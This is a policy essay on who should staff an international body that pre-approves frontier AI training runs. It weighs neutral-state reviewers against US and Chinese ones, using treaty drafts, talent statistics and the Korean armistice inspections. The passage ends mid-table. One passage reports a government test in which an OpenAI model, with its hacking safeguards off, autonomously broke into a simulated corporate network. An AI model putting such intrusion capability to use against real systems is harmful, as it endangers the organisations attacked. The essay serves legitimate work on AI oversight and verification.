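# Who should review frontier AI training runs: staff from neutral states or from the leading AI powers

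## What would a reviewer see, and why would nationality matter?

An AI developer makes a model by running a very large computation, known as a training run, on thousands of specialised chips. Several proposals for international AI governance would have an outside body examine the largest runs before they start and decide whether they may go ahead. No such body exists as of December 2026. If states created one, it would need staff who can understand the technical plans of the leading AI companies, and most people with that skill work in the United States or China. Those two countries would also gain most from reading each other's plans. This is why people disagree about whether the reviewers should be citizens of neutral states, citizens of the two rivals, or a mixture.

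### Training runs and approval in advance

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to an input. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, which the developer's software sets during training. In the long first stage, pre-training, the software repeatedly feeds the model text, images or computer code, measures how badly the model predicts them, and adjusts the weights slightly. Post-training then refines the model. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time.

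Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24.

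Pre-approval means that the developer may not begin a training run until a reviewer agrees. Someone testing a finished model can question it and learn a good deal about its dangers without learning how the developer built it. Before the run there is no model to question, and as Scher and colleagues concede, no one can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do. The reviewer therefore has to judge the training plan, which is what competitors would most like to read.

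### The contents of the file

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their November 2025 text is a full draft treaty, unusually specific about what a state would hand over. Under Article IV, paragraph 2(a), a state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to a technical secretariat before the run starts. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. The secretariat may ask for any further document, and it agrees in advance on a set of small changes the developer may make during the run. It can also demand checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

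The inspectors (both American and Chinese ones must approve each run) also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. So they would have to understand the methods, not just skim the file for the size of the run. The draft defines methods broadly: the architecture, how the developer selects and generates data, how the work is divided among chips, and the training algorithms, including those for reinforcement learning.

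The draft is an imperfect guide to frontier review because it bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, apart from exceptions that the secretariat may grant. Most of the files it calls for would therefore describe models well behind the leading ones. A body that licensed frontier runs would presumably need at least as much documentation, and that documentation would be more valuable to a thief.

| Item | What a reader learns from it | Can a person carry it out in memory? |
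| --- | --- | --- |
| Training code | The exact procedure, step by step | The ideas, yes; the full text, no |
| Data mixture | The proportions of web text, code, mathematics and machine-written material, and the filters | Yes |
| The data itself | The material the model learns from | No |
| Architecture | The number, size and arrangement of the model's parts | Largely |
| Reinforcement-learning methods | Which tasks the model practises and how the developer scores them | In outline |
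| Compute estimate | The scale of the run, and so the developer's means and ambitions | Yes, it is one number |
| Interim models | The weights at a given moment, and how well they perform | The test results, yes; the weights, no |

### What fits in a reviewer's head

The last column matters more than the other two for the choice of staff. Model weights are too large to memorize. A trillion of them, at two bytes each, fill two terabytes, so stealing them takes a storage device or a network connection, and guards and engineers know how to control both. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility, their access to the data is supervised and logged, and review takes place on site or through approved secure systems. A corrupt inspector could still help an intruder, so identity still matters, but these controls work in much the same way on a Swiss inspector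 as on a Chinese or an American one.

Methods are harder to protect, because a reviewer can pass one on in a sentence or two. The reviewer might reveal which setting keeps a very large run from collapsing, or which scoring rule made reinforcement learning work on some class of problem. Even the news that a plausible idea failed can save a competitor from trying it. A search at the gate won't find what a reviewer remembers. The leak may also be unintentional, since someone who later takes a job at another laboratory can hardly forget what they read. Protecting these secrets therefore depends on whom the reviewer wants to help, who can put pressure on them, and where they will work next. Governments use nationality as a rough indicator of those things.

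A remembered method has limited value. A rival still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, and other laboratories may find the same method within months. Outsiders cannot measure how much of a leading developer's advantage comes from such compact ideas and how much comes from scale and accumulated engineering.

American law already ties this kind of secret to citizenship. *§ 734.15 Release*, a rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), counts technology or source code as "released" when a foreign person learns what it contains by inspecting it, or when somebody describes it to that person in speech or writing, even if no file is transferred. A companion BIS rule treats a release inside the United States as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born engineer who has since become a Swiss citizen therefore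 counts as Swiss, which would matter a good deal to anyone recruiting for a neutral team. The rules do not cover published information, and under BIS's *Part 734*, an export that is covered does not necessarily need a licence.

### The quarrel over distillation

Fear of losing know-how to the other side is a current issue between Washington and Beijing. In 2026 it centred on distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation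 is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale, the use of proxy services to get around the American companies' regional restrictions and terms of use, and its place at the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. They add that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

China rejected all of this the next day. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in the state-run Global Times called distillation a common and neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, the ministry had already accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry responded that China's progress came from its own technological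 strength (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

The American claim that the practice is widespread is well supported. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. Their report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The effect of distillation is much less clear. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chen and Li object that the advisory offers no evidence, and some of its details do look careless. It dates DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between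 late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

Distillation uses the answers of publicly available models, not leaked training files, so the dispute is no evidence that inspectors leak. But a government that treats the harvesting of answers as a security matter will not readily let the other side's citizens read the training file, which reveals far more about the data mixture, reinforcement-learning methods and abandoned attempts behind a model. Beijing's counter-charge suggests that China also thinks it has something to lose. Even when Chinese developers publish a model's weights, they often keep the data and much of the training code private.

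### The transparency-security tradeoff

Arms control faced this difficulty long before AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to limiting arms, because the access needed to show that a state is complying may also reveal things that help an adversary. They model this as bargaining between two states, one of which could secretly arm while the other monitors it.

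A deal in their model has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that cheating must not pay. Write τ for the chance that monitoring catches a covert effort that has not yet succeeded, and λ for the chance that the effort succeeds in a given period. The state that could arm will keep to the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the value the deal creates beyond what the two sides would get if it broke down, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the cheating state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it gets if the other side catches and punishes it, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheating state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is the net gain from trying to cheat. The inequality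 sets a minimum for τ, which rises when cheating would work quickly or would greatly shift the balance of power.

The security requirement sets a ceiling on openness. As the inspected state opens up, the monitoring state learns more that it could use in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would do better to break the deal and exploit what it knows. An agreement is possible only if the floor lies at or below the ceiling. When openness gives away secrets too fast, no level of access satisfies both sides. They argue that in the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had suspended the weapons programmes in question by 1996, because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow the regime.

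More hopefully, the model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Better technology does not necessarily bring such monitoring closer. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) applies the same tradeoff to tools such as small satellites and AI, and concludes that they can make both monitoring and espionage easier.

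Coe and Vaynman argue that the severity of the tradeoff depends on how closely the restricted activity resembles permitted ones and on what other secrets are kept beside it. Both factors make the tradeoff severe for frontier AI. A dangerous run uses the same chips and much of the same code as a harmless one. The reviewer also has to read the secret itself, because the code that would show compliance is the code worth stealing, whereas a missile inspector might only glimpse a secret while counting missiles. But Coe and Vaynman expect milder risks where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them, which describes the American laboratories fairly well.

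### A team that leaks and a team that misjudges

A badly chosen review team may leak one power's methods to the other, or it may misjudge, approving a dangerous run or refusing a harmless one. Coe and Vaynman assume no false alarms in their model, but a body that reviews AI plans could not, since a reviewer who does not understand an unfamiliar method may well block it to be safe. A reviewer from a competing country might also block it on purpose and claim to be cautious, which would be hard for outsiders to tell from an honest mistake.

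In the model, staffing affects both the floor and the ceiling. A team that passes secrets to the rival lowers the ceiling, because each degree of openness gives more away. A team with weak expertise has trouble reaching the floor, because it catches less in the same file. To be equally sure, it needs more documents and longer interviews, which give it more information that could leak. Choosing less expert reviewers to protect secrets can therefore undo some of that protection.

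Many of the people best able to judge the file are likely to be citizens of the rival power, the country with the most to gain from seeing it. Reviewers from elsewhere have less obvious reason to pass anything on, but the body would have to find enough of them who can do the work. Members of a mixed team could check one another's verdicts, but the file would still be shown to the rival. Under the MIRI draft, the secretariat would share information about declared runs with both the United States and China to support their own verification. If that information included methods, using neutral staff would protect very little.

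### Three meanings of "neutral"

In international law, a permanently neutral state such as Switzerland or Austria has a duty to stay out of other countries' wars and to join no military alliance. A state can also be called neutral in a particular conflict if it did not fight in it, whatever its alliances. The Korean armistice of 1953 defined neutral nations this way. In the loosest sense, which is political, a state is neutral between two rivals if each accepts that it does not belong to the other's side.

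Only the political meaning, acceptability to both powers, is much use for AI review, and "neutral state" has that meaning from here on. Legal neutrality is not enough, since Beijing could object to a permanently neutral country whose companies and export rules follow Washington's. It is not necessary either, since Singapore has no such legal status and might still be acceptable to both governments. The nearest equivalent to staying out of a war would be having no frontier developer of one's own. Many of America's NATO allies would pass that test, but China would have reason to dispute their neutrality. No treaty can make acceptability permanent, because either power can withdraw it. A government that accepts a country may also still object to one of its citizens who spent ten years at an American laboratory.

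The United States sometimes restricts all foreigners, not only those from rival states. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. The order concerned finished models rather than training details, and Anthropic understood the worry to be a way around the models' safeguards. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that one of the rules the Commerce Department cited deals with military-intelligence users from a listed set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions by the end of the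 month. A similarly broad order on training files would shut out a Swiss or Singaporean reviewer along with a Chinese one, so a treaty that relied on neutral staff would need American law to make an exception for them.

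## How much of the needed expertise lies outside the United States and China?

About a quarter of the world's leading AI researchers, several thousand people, work outside the United States and China. A review body might need only about a hundred, so neutral states have enough researchers to staff one. But few of them have the experience needed to judge a frontier training run, because nearly all such runs take place inside American and Chinese companies.

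### Where the researchers work

The longest-running count covers researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large AI conference that rejects about three-quarters of submissions. It began with the 2019 conference, and *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the think tank MacroPolo, extended it to 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) applies the same method to the 2025 conference, sampling more than 10,000 of its 25,677 authors. The 2019 figures below come from another Carnegie publication, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The two Carnegie publications give slightly different figures for 2022, so that year's figures are shown as ranges.

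| Conference year | Working in the United States | Working in China | Working elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| 2022 | 42–46% | 27–28% | 27–30% |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | 25% |

China's share of authors has grown mostly as the American share has shrunk. The share from all other countries has fallen slightly, but it was still a quarter of the total in 2025, or about 6,400 people.

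One point of comparison for the number of experts a review body would need is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the global ban on those weapons. It has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. A body reviewing AI training runs might have a lighter workload. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to deal with five to ten companies, each making a frontier run once or twice a year, or at most twenty cases a year. A treaty with a low reporting threshold, like the MIRI draft's 10^22 FLOP, would produce many more cases, though most would be much simpler.

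### Passports and former employers

These surveys record where people work, but eligibility under a treaty would probably depend on citizenship. The surveys use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. By that measure, 57% of the 2025 authors came from China, 13% from the United States and 30% from the rest of the world.

Some of that 30% work in the United States, and they may be the most valuable group for a review body. An Indian or Dutch engineer at an American laboratory can have frontier experience while being a citizen of a third country. But this group's share of the American AI workforce seems to have shrunk. In 2019, 42% of the sampled researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree outside the United States and China. By 2022, on MacroPolo's figures, only 25% had.

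They would also be awkward recruits. Some have since become American citizens, and a government may care more about a person's former employer than their nationality. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the American government's largest pool of people who can test frontier models. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. The reason was domestic politics, since Anthropic had fallen out with parts of the administration. But if Washington can reject someone for having worked at an American laboratory, Beijing would have at least as good a reason to reject a Swiss reviewer with the same history.

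Third-country reviewers who know Chinese laboratories from the inside would be even harder to find. Researchers who move between China and the United States mostly go to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment counts 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never worked or studied outside China. A team of neutral nationals would therefore probably know American practice better than Chinese practice. That could lead to more mistakes about Chinese files, and Beijing might well see those mistakes as bias.

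### Why a publication record is a poor guide

A NeurIPS paper shows that its authors can do original research, but they may never have trained a very large model. The conference covers many topics, including ways to compress models or adapt them to new tasks, and researchers can do much of this work on a handful of chips. Frontier training also requires practical judgement that rarely appears in papers. For example, engineers have to judge whether a jump in the error rate is harmless or the start of a collapse, and whether a method that worked on a small model will work on one a hundred times larger.

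People learn these things mostly inside companies, which have been publishing less. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 "notable" models from 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Industry produced 87 of them and universities produced one. Developers released 80 without their training code, and only four with code under an open-source licence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of the run for several of their largest models. An academic in Zurich or Singapore who read everything published would still lack much of what a reviewer needs to know.

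Notable models are far more concentrated in a few countries than researchers are. The United States produced 50 of them and China 30. South Korea came third with five, four of them from one company laboratory, LG AI Research. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since Epoch AI includes models for their historical significance or because other researchers cite them often. The British figure probably understates British expertise, because the index counts the work of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, under Google.

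Computing power limits who can gain the experience. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% or so, roughly in line with the talent figures, is scattered over many countries, and most of those chips are probably never used together on one large run. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so some of the chips outside the United States must also belong to them. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to a dashboard kept by Dror Poleg that uses Epoch AI's list of models.

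However, the AI Index also reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights). Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. A modest laboratory can do this work, and data selection is a large part of what a reviewer would have to judge. Someone who has only trained small models may therefore understand the data section of a frontier file quite well. They would be less able to judge the parts that depend on scale, such as how the developer divides the work among tens of thousands of chips.

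### Nine possible sources of reviewers

The AI Index also counts people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. These numbers are larger because the group is much broader than NeurIPS authors. The table shows them alongside the notable models of 2025 for nine countries that might supply reviewers.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Treaty ally of the United States? |
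| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 50,460 | None listed | No |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 1 | Yes |
| Canada | 31,450 | 1 | Yes |
| France | 18,820 | 1 | Yes |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | None | No |
| Singapore | 6,610 | None listed | No |
| Japan | 6,280 | None listed | Yes |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 5 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | None listed | No |

The four countries without an American alliance have about 70,000 of the 167,000 people in the table, but 50,000 of those are in India, and Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates together have fewer than 20,000. American allies produced all eight models from these nine countries. Any frontier experience outside the United States and China is concentrated in the countries that China would be most likely to refuse.

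Neither Washington nor Beijing has had to say whose reviewers it would accept, so any ranking of the nine is guesswork. Britain, Canada and France have strong researchers, and the United States would presumably be comfortable with them, but China would have an obvious objection to all three. Britain may also have fewer researchers than its reputation suggests. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from the data company Digital Science that put the number of active AI researchers in China above the total for the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined.

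South Korea is the most interesting of the allies because its researchers are good and likely to stay. In the Carnegie survey, 77% of its top talent remains in the country, a rate second only to America's, and the Korean university KAIST ranks third in the world for producing such people. 이 (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상*) that the country has become the fourth most common workplace for them. The AI Index puts South Korea near the bottom of the nine by number of people, which shows how much these counts depend on whom they include. Apart from the alliance, the difficulty is that South Korea has its own developers, so a reviewer from Seoul could take an American or Chinese method home to a competitor.

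Japan has the same alliance as South Korea and a slightly larger pool in the AI Index, but no notable model listed for 2025. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Japan, like France and Germany, had only a marginal share of the world's large AI computing clusters, although all three had long been leaders in scientific supercomputing.

Singapore looks like the best compromise between skill and acceptability. Two of its universities now rank thirteenth and sixteenth in the Carnegie survey, and neither was in the top twenty in 2022. It has almost as many AI authors and inventors per head as Switzerland, which leads the world. But the total is only 6,610 people, who have to fill every AI job in the country. The US government might also worry about the region. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of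 exports to China, a pattern consistent with chip smuggling. Those figures don't cover Singapore, but they show how a country that trades with both sides can attract suspicion even if its government hasn't chosen a side.

Switzerland is legally neutral and has about 10,000 AI authors and inventors, 44% of whom hold doctorates. But its position in the most selective research is weakening. ETH Zurich, its best-known technical university, has dropped out of the Carnegie ranking of top institutions. The AI Index lists no Swiss model among the notable models of 2025, and only two from Europe, one French and one British.

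India has the largest pool in the table, but only 19% of its AI authors and inventors have doctorates, and it loses more of them to emigration than any other country the index tracks. It also has a border dispute with China, which would give Beijing a reason to object to Indian reviewers. The Emirates have the smallest pool of the nine and could perhaps supply a few good reviewers, but not a whole staff.

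A review body that hired only from Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates would need about one in every 200 of their AI authors and inventors to fill a hundred posts. That is feasible in principle, but if only one in fifty of them had the right background, the body would have to hire a quarter of those who did.

### What governments' own testers can do

Britain provides the best evidence that a third country can do serious technical work on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government's technology department, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether an AI model could find its own way in. The designers reviewed the network's security and planted no weaknesses. The Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on the network, with their safeguards against hacking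 switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all twelve attempts.

Experts had taken five months to design the network, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026), which cites The Guardian. The model's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't mean that a member of the public could break into a real company this way. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

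So a government with no frontier developer of its own can build a test that reveals something important about an American model. But the institute was testing a finished model. Its staff had to understand how attackers break into networks and how to run an AI agent for hours, but not what data OpenAI had used or how it had scored the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Someone reviewing a training plan would have to predict from those details how the model would turn out.

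Belfield treats the two jobs as separate stages of regulation. Before a frontier run, the developer would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power station does. It would include evidence about the model's expected capabilities and the developer's security measures, along with a plan for testing. This requirement might later become formal pre-approval, like the permission regulators require for a rocket launch. After the run, independent testers would examine the model, and regulators could decide whether to allow its release.

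Neutral staff would be better suited to Belfield's version of the pre-run review, which assesses a safety argument, than to the MIRI draft's check of the training code. They can ask whether the planned tests would catch a dangerous ability, which staff at the British institute already know how to judge. But the developer chooses the evidence in this lighter review, and a reviewer who cannot read the code has to trust the developer's claim that the description matches the run.

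The leading powers have little experience of pre-run review either. CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but these are voluntary and it has no power to block a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. According to the Asia Society, China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Americans and Chinese have an advantage in reviewing training plans because their companies write them, and many of their engineers have seen good and bad ones. But neither government has developed a method of review that neutral states would have to catch up with.

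American testing is also becoming more secret. The June order sets up a classified benchmark for hacking ability. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. Foreign reviewers without clearance can't learn from this work. The more evaluation methods governments classify, the further staff from neutral states will fall behind, even if their universities keep producing good researchers.

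Existing partnerships also follow alliance lines. Belfield's 2024 account of the international network of AI safety institutes lists ten countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany and Italy. Apart from the United States itself, all but Singapore are US treaty allies. An international body that recruited from these institutes would get the most experienced government testers outside the two powers, but China would see a team made up almost entirely of US allies.

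### The pay gap

Even where suitable people exist, a review body would have to persuade them to take the job. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, put international weapons inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with few well-paid private jobs, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, whereas AI companies would compete for the people a review body needs.

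Paying a hundred reviewers engineers' salaries would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, far less than the billions of dollars that Belfield expected a single frontier run to cost before long. Governments could cover the bill with a small fee on each application. The obstacles are more political than financial. Member states would have to accept paying a reviewer many times what a nuclear inspector earns, and a body funded by application fees would lose income whenever it discouraged applications.

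Many researchers who could work for a technology company evidently prefer a university, even at a lower salary. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 leading researchers who had studied in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Of the 87 who were still at American institutions six years later, 40 were professors and 41 worked for companies. A review body could offer some of what attracts people to universities, such as public purpose and a secure post. But it would recruit mostly academics, who are less likely to have taken part in a frontier run, and it couldn't let them publish what they read.

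The review body may not offer secure jobs. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses experienced people as a result. They also expect AI capabilities to change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas the OPCW's inspection procedures have stayed largely the same since 1997. Seven years would span at least three such cycles and perhaps fourteen. The knowledge of a reviewer who left an AI laboratory to join the body would be out of date long before the contract ended, unless the body kept retraining its staff.

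### Could a neutral body train its own reviewers?

DeepSeek's history suggests that people can learn frontier methods without working abroad, since more than half of its authors did so. But they learned by building models together at a company with many chips, and a course of lectures would not have had the same effect.

A neutral body could give its staff some of that practice. The estimate by Scher and colleagues implies that a thousand H100 chips, costing about $31 million, could perform 10^24 operations in twelve days and repeat a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about five weeks, if they worked together as efficiently as a group of sixteen. Large clusters lose some time to communication and breakdowns, so both runs would take longer in practice, but Switzerland or Singapore could afford the chips. Trainees could plan a run and find out why things went wrong. They could also practise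 on files with deliberate faults, such as a forbidden technique disguised as an ordinary one.

Current frontier runs are far larger. In 2024 regulators were already using 10^26 operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny, and a thousand H100s would need more than three years to perform that many. Trainees would still have only secondhand knowledge of problems that don't appear in smaller runs. AI systems that help people read code could partly make up for this lack of experience.

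For the rest, the body would need teachers from the leading companies, so the developers under review would decide what the reviewers learned. They might leave out a recent method to protect it, and the reviewers would then fail to recognise it in a file. The developers would also know which tricks the course had covered. Teachers from both countries would help, since an American engineer has good reason to explain how a Chinese company might cheat, and a Chinese engineer has good reason to do the same for American companies. Either government could still stop the lessons. If the United States issued another order against all foreign nationals, like that of June 2026, and it covered training methods, every neutral trainee would have to go home.

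A neutral state could avoid relying on foreigners to train its reviewers by building frontier models itself. Its engineers would then have first-hand experience, but its companies would compete with the ones under review. South Korea is already partway to building such models. The more a country's reviewers learn from its own industry, the more that industry stands to gain from the files they read.

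## What happened when neutral states supervised the Korean armistice?

The Korean War stopped in July 1953 with an armistice that limited how many troops and weapons either side could bring in. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, made up of officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, was responsible for checking compliance. Its inspections lasted less than three years. North Korea showed the inspectors almost nothing, and the Polish and Czechoslovak members secretly took instructions from China. In June 1956 the American-led command expelled the inspection teams from the South.

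Half of the argument for neutral staff is that both sides will trust them and let them work, and the Korean case tests that claim. We can't tell from it whether neutral states have enough people who could judge an AI training file, because counting soldiers and aircraft takes little specialized expertise.

### Choosing the neutral states

North Korea and China fought the war against South Korea and the United Nations Command, a mostly American force. During the armistice talks, the UN Command wanted each side to inspect the other's forces without restriction. North Korea and China wanted less inspection and refused. On 3 December 1951, they proposed that neutral states do the inspecting, and only at agreed places of entry, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic papers.

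The negotiators then had to decide which countries were neutral. The American general who led the UN Command reported that the Communist side would accept any state not directly taking part in the fighting, such as Poland or Czechoslovakia, and would also accept Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark (Ridgway, *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs*). The two sides could perhaps have formed a commission from those last three, but each preferred to nominate its own candidates. The UN Command chose Sweden, Switzerland and Norway. In February 1952 the Communist side chose Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union.

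The Soviet Union was the leading Communist power, but it qualified as neutral because it had no acknowledged combat troops in Korea. The UN Command would not accept it. In May 1952 the two sides agreed on two nominees each, and dropped the Soviet Union and Norway. The governments had bargained over who was neutral much as they bargained over repairing airfields. According to an American military history on Korean War Online, the UN Command offered a package in which it gave way on one dispute and asked the Communists to give way on two. They rejected the package, but afterwards neither Soviet membership nor airfield repair was an issue.

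The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the fighting in Korea. Czechoslovakia qualified even though it had sent a field hospital to North Korea in 1952 and its government blamed North Korea's opponents for the war.

The Swiss government disliked being one side's choice. In August 1952 the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told the cabinet that Switzerland would be the neutral of the United States and the UN, and therefore of one of the warring parties. Before accepting, the Swiss told Washington in writing that they would act for both sides. Their worry proved justified when the negotiators needed a neutral country to take charge of prisoners who refused to go home. The UN Command suggested Switzerland, but the North Korean general Nam Il turned it down because the UN Command had already picked it for the supervisory commission, as Korean War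 Online recounts. The Communist side had called Switzerland acceptable in 1951, and only who nominated it had changed since then.

### Twenty teams and no casting vote

Under the armistice rules described in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006), each side could replace departing soldiers one for one, with no more than 35,000 arrivals a month. It could replace worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition piece for piece, with items of the same type and effectiveness. Replacement troops and equipment had to pass through ten "ports of entry", five in the North and five in the South, which included railway stations and airfields as well as harbours.

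Four senior officers, one from each neutral state, ran the commission. Each of its twenty inspection teams had two officers from the states the UN Command had nominated and two from the states the Communist side had nominated. Ten teams were based at the ports. The other ten waited at Panmunjom, on the line between the two armies, to investigate reported violations elsewhere. The commission reported to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side.

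Nobody had a casting vote at either level. If the Poles and Czechoslovaks voted together and the Swiss abstained, the northern side won by two votes to one, so the Swiss had to vote with Sweden to force a tie. Switzerland tried to judge each case separately, but the voting rule pushed it into one of the two blocs. Swiss diplomats complained that this made their country look like the advocate of one party.

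The teams also depended on the people they were inspecting. Poland and Czechoslovakia sent about 300 men each, because they wanted to run their own supplies and communications. Sweden sent 75 and Switzerland 96, and both relied on the armistice parties for these services. The Poles also needed help from the Americans in the South. In November 1955 an American military plane carrying three Polish officers from the port of Kunsan hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Przystanek Historia's *Deaths of Polish communist officers in Korea* reports that, in the quarrel that followed, Chinese and North Korean officials suggested accusing South Korea of sabotage. The UN Command blamed the weather and did not disclose that the 22-year-old pilot lacked experience of such flights and had ignored the forecast.

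AI reviewers who read a training file at a company's premises, on its computers, would also depend on their hosts. A broken computer or a late document could start the same sort of argument, because reviewers would have trouble telling an accident from obstruction.

### What the inspectors could see

The inspectors had little to look at in the North. They had to announce each check two hours in advance. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they inspected about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean declaration exactly. At Sinanju there was no traffic. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, went to Sinuiju in November 1953 with a party of about thirty, including interpreters and liaison officers. They found boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap metal at another. Their hosts twice refused to let them walk across the bridge to China as tourists.

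James M. Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, later wrote that there was strong evidence that North Korea had brought in military aircraft through places other than the agreed ports. The inspectors were badly placed to detect this. Grafström thought effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

The South was more open at first. The teams there watched the UN Command rotate large numbers of troops and replace equipment. But Grafström complained in November 1953 that the command was careless with its reports on weapons, which made the figures hard for the Swedes and Swiss to evaluate. In the spring of 1954, the southern side copied the North's restrictions.

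| | North Korea | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
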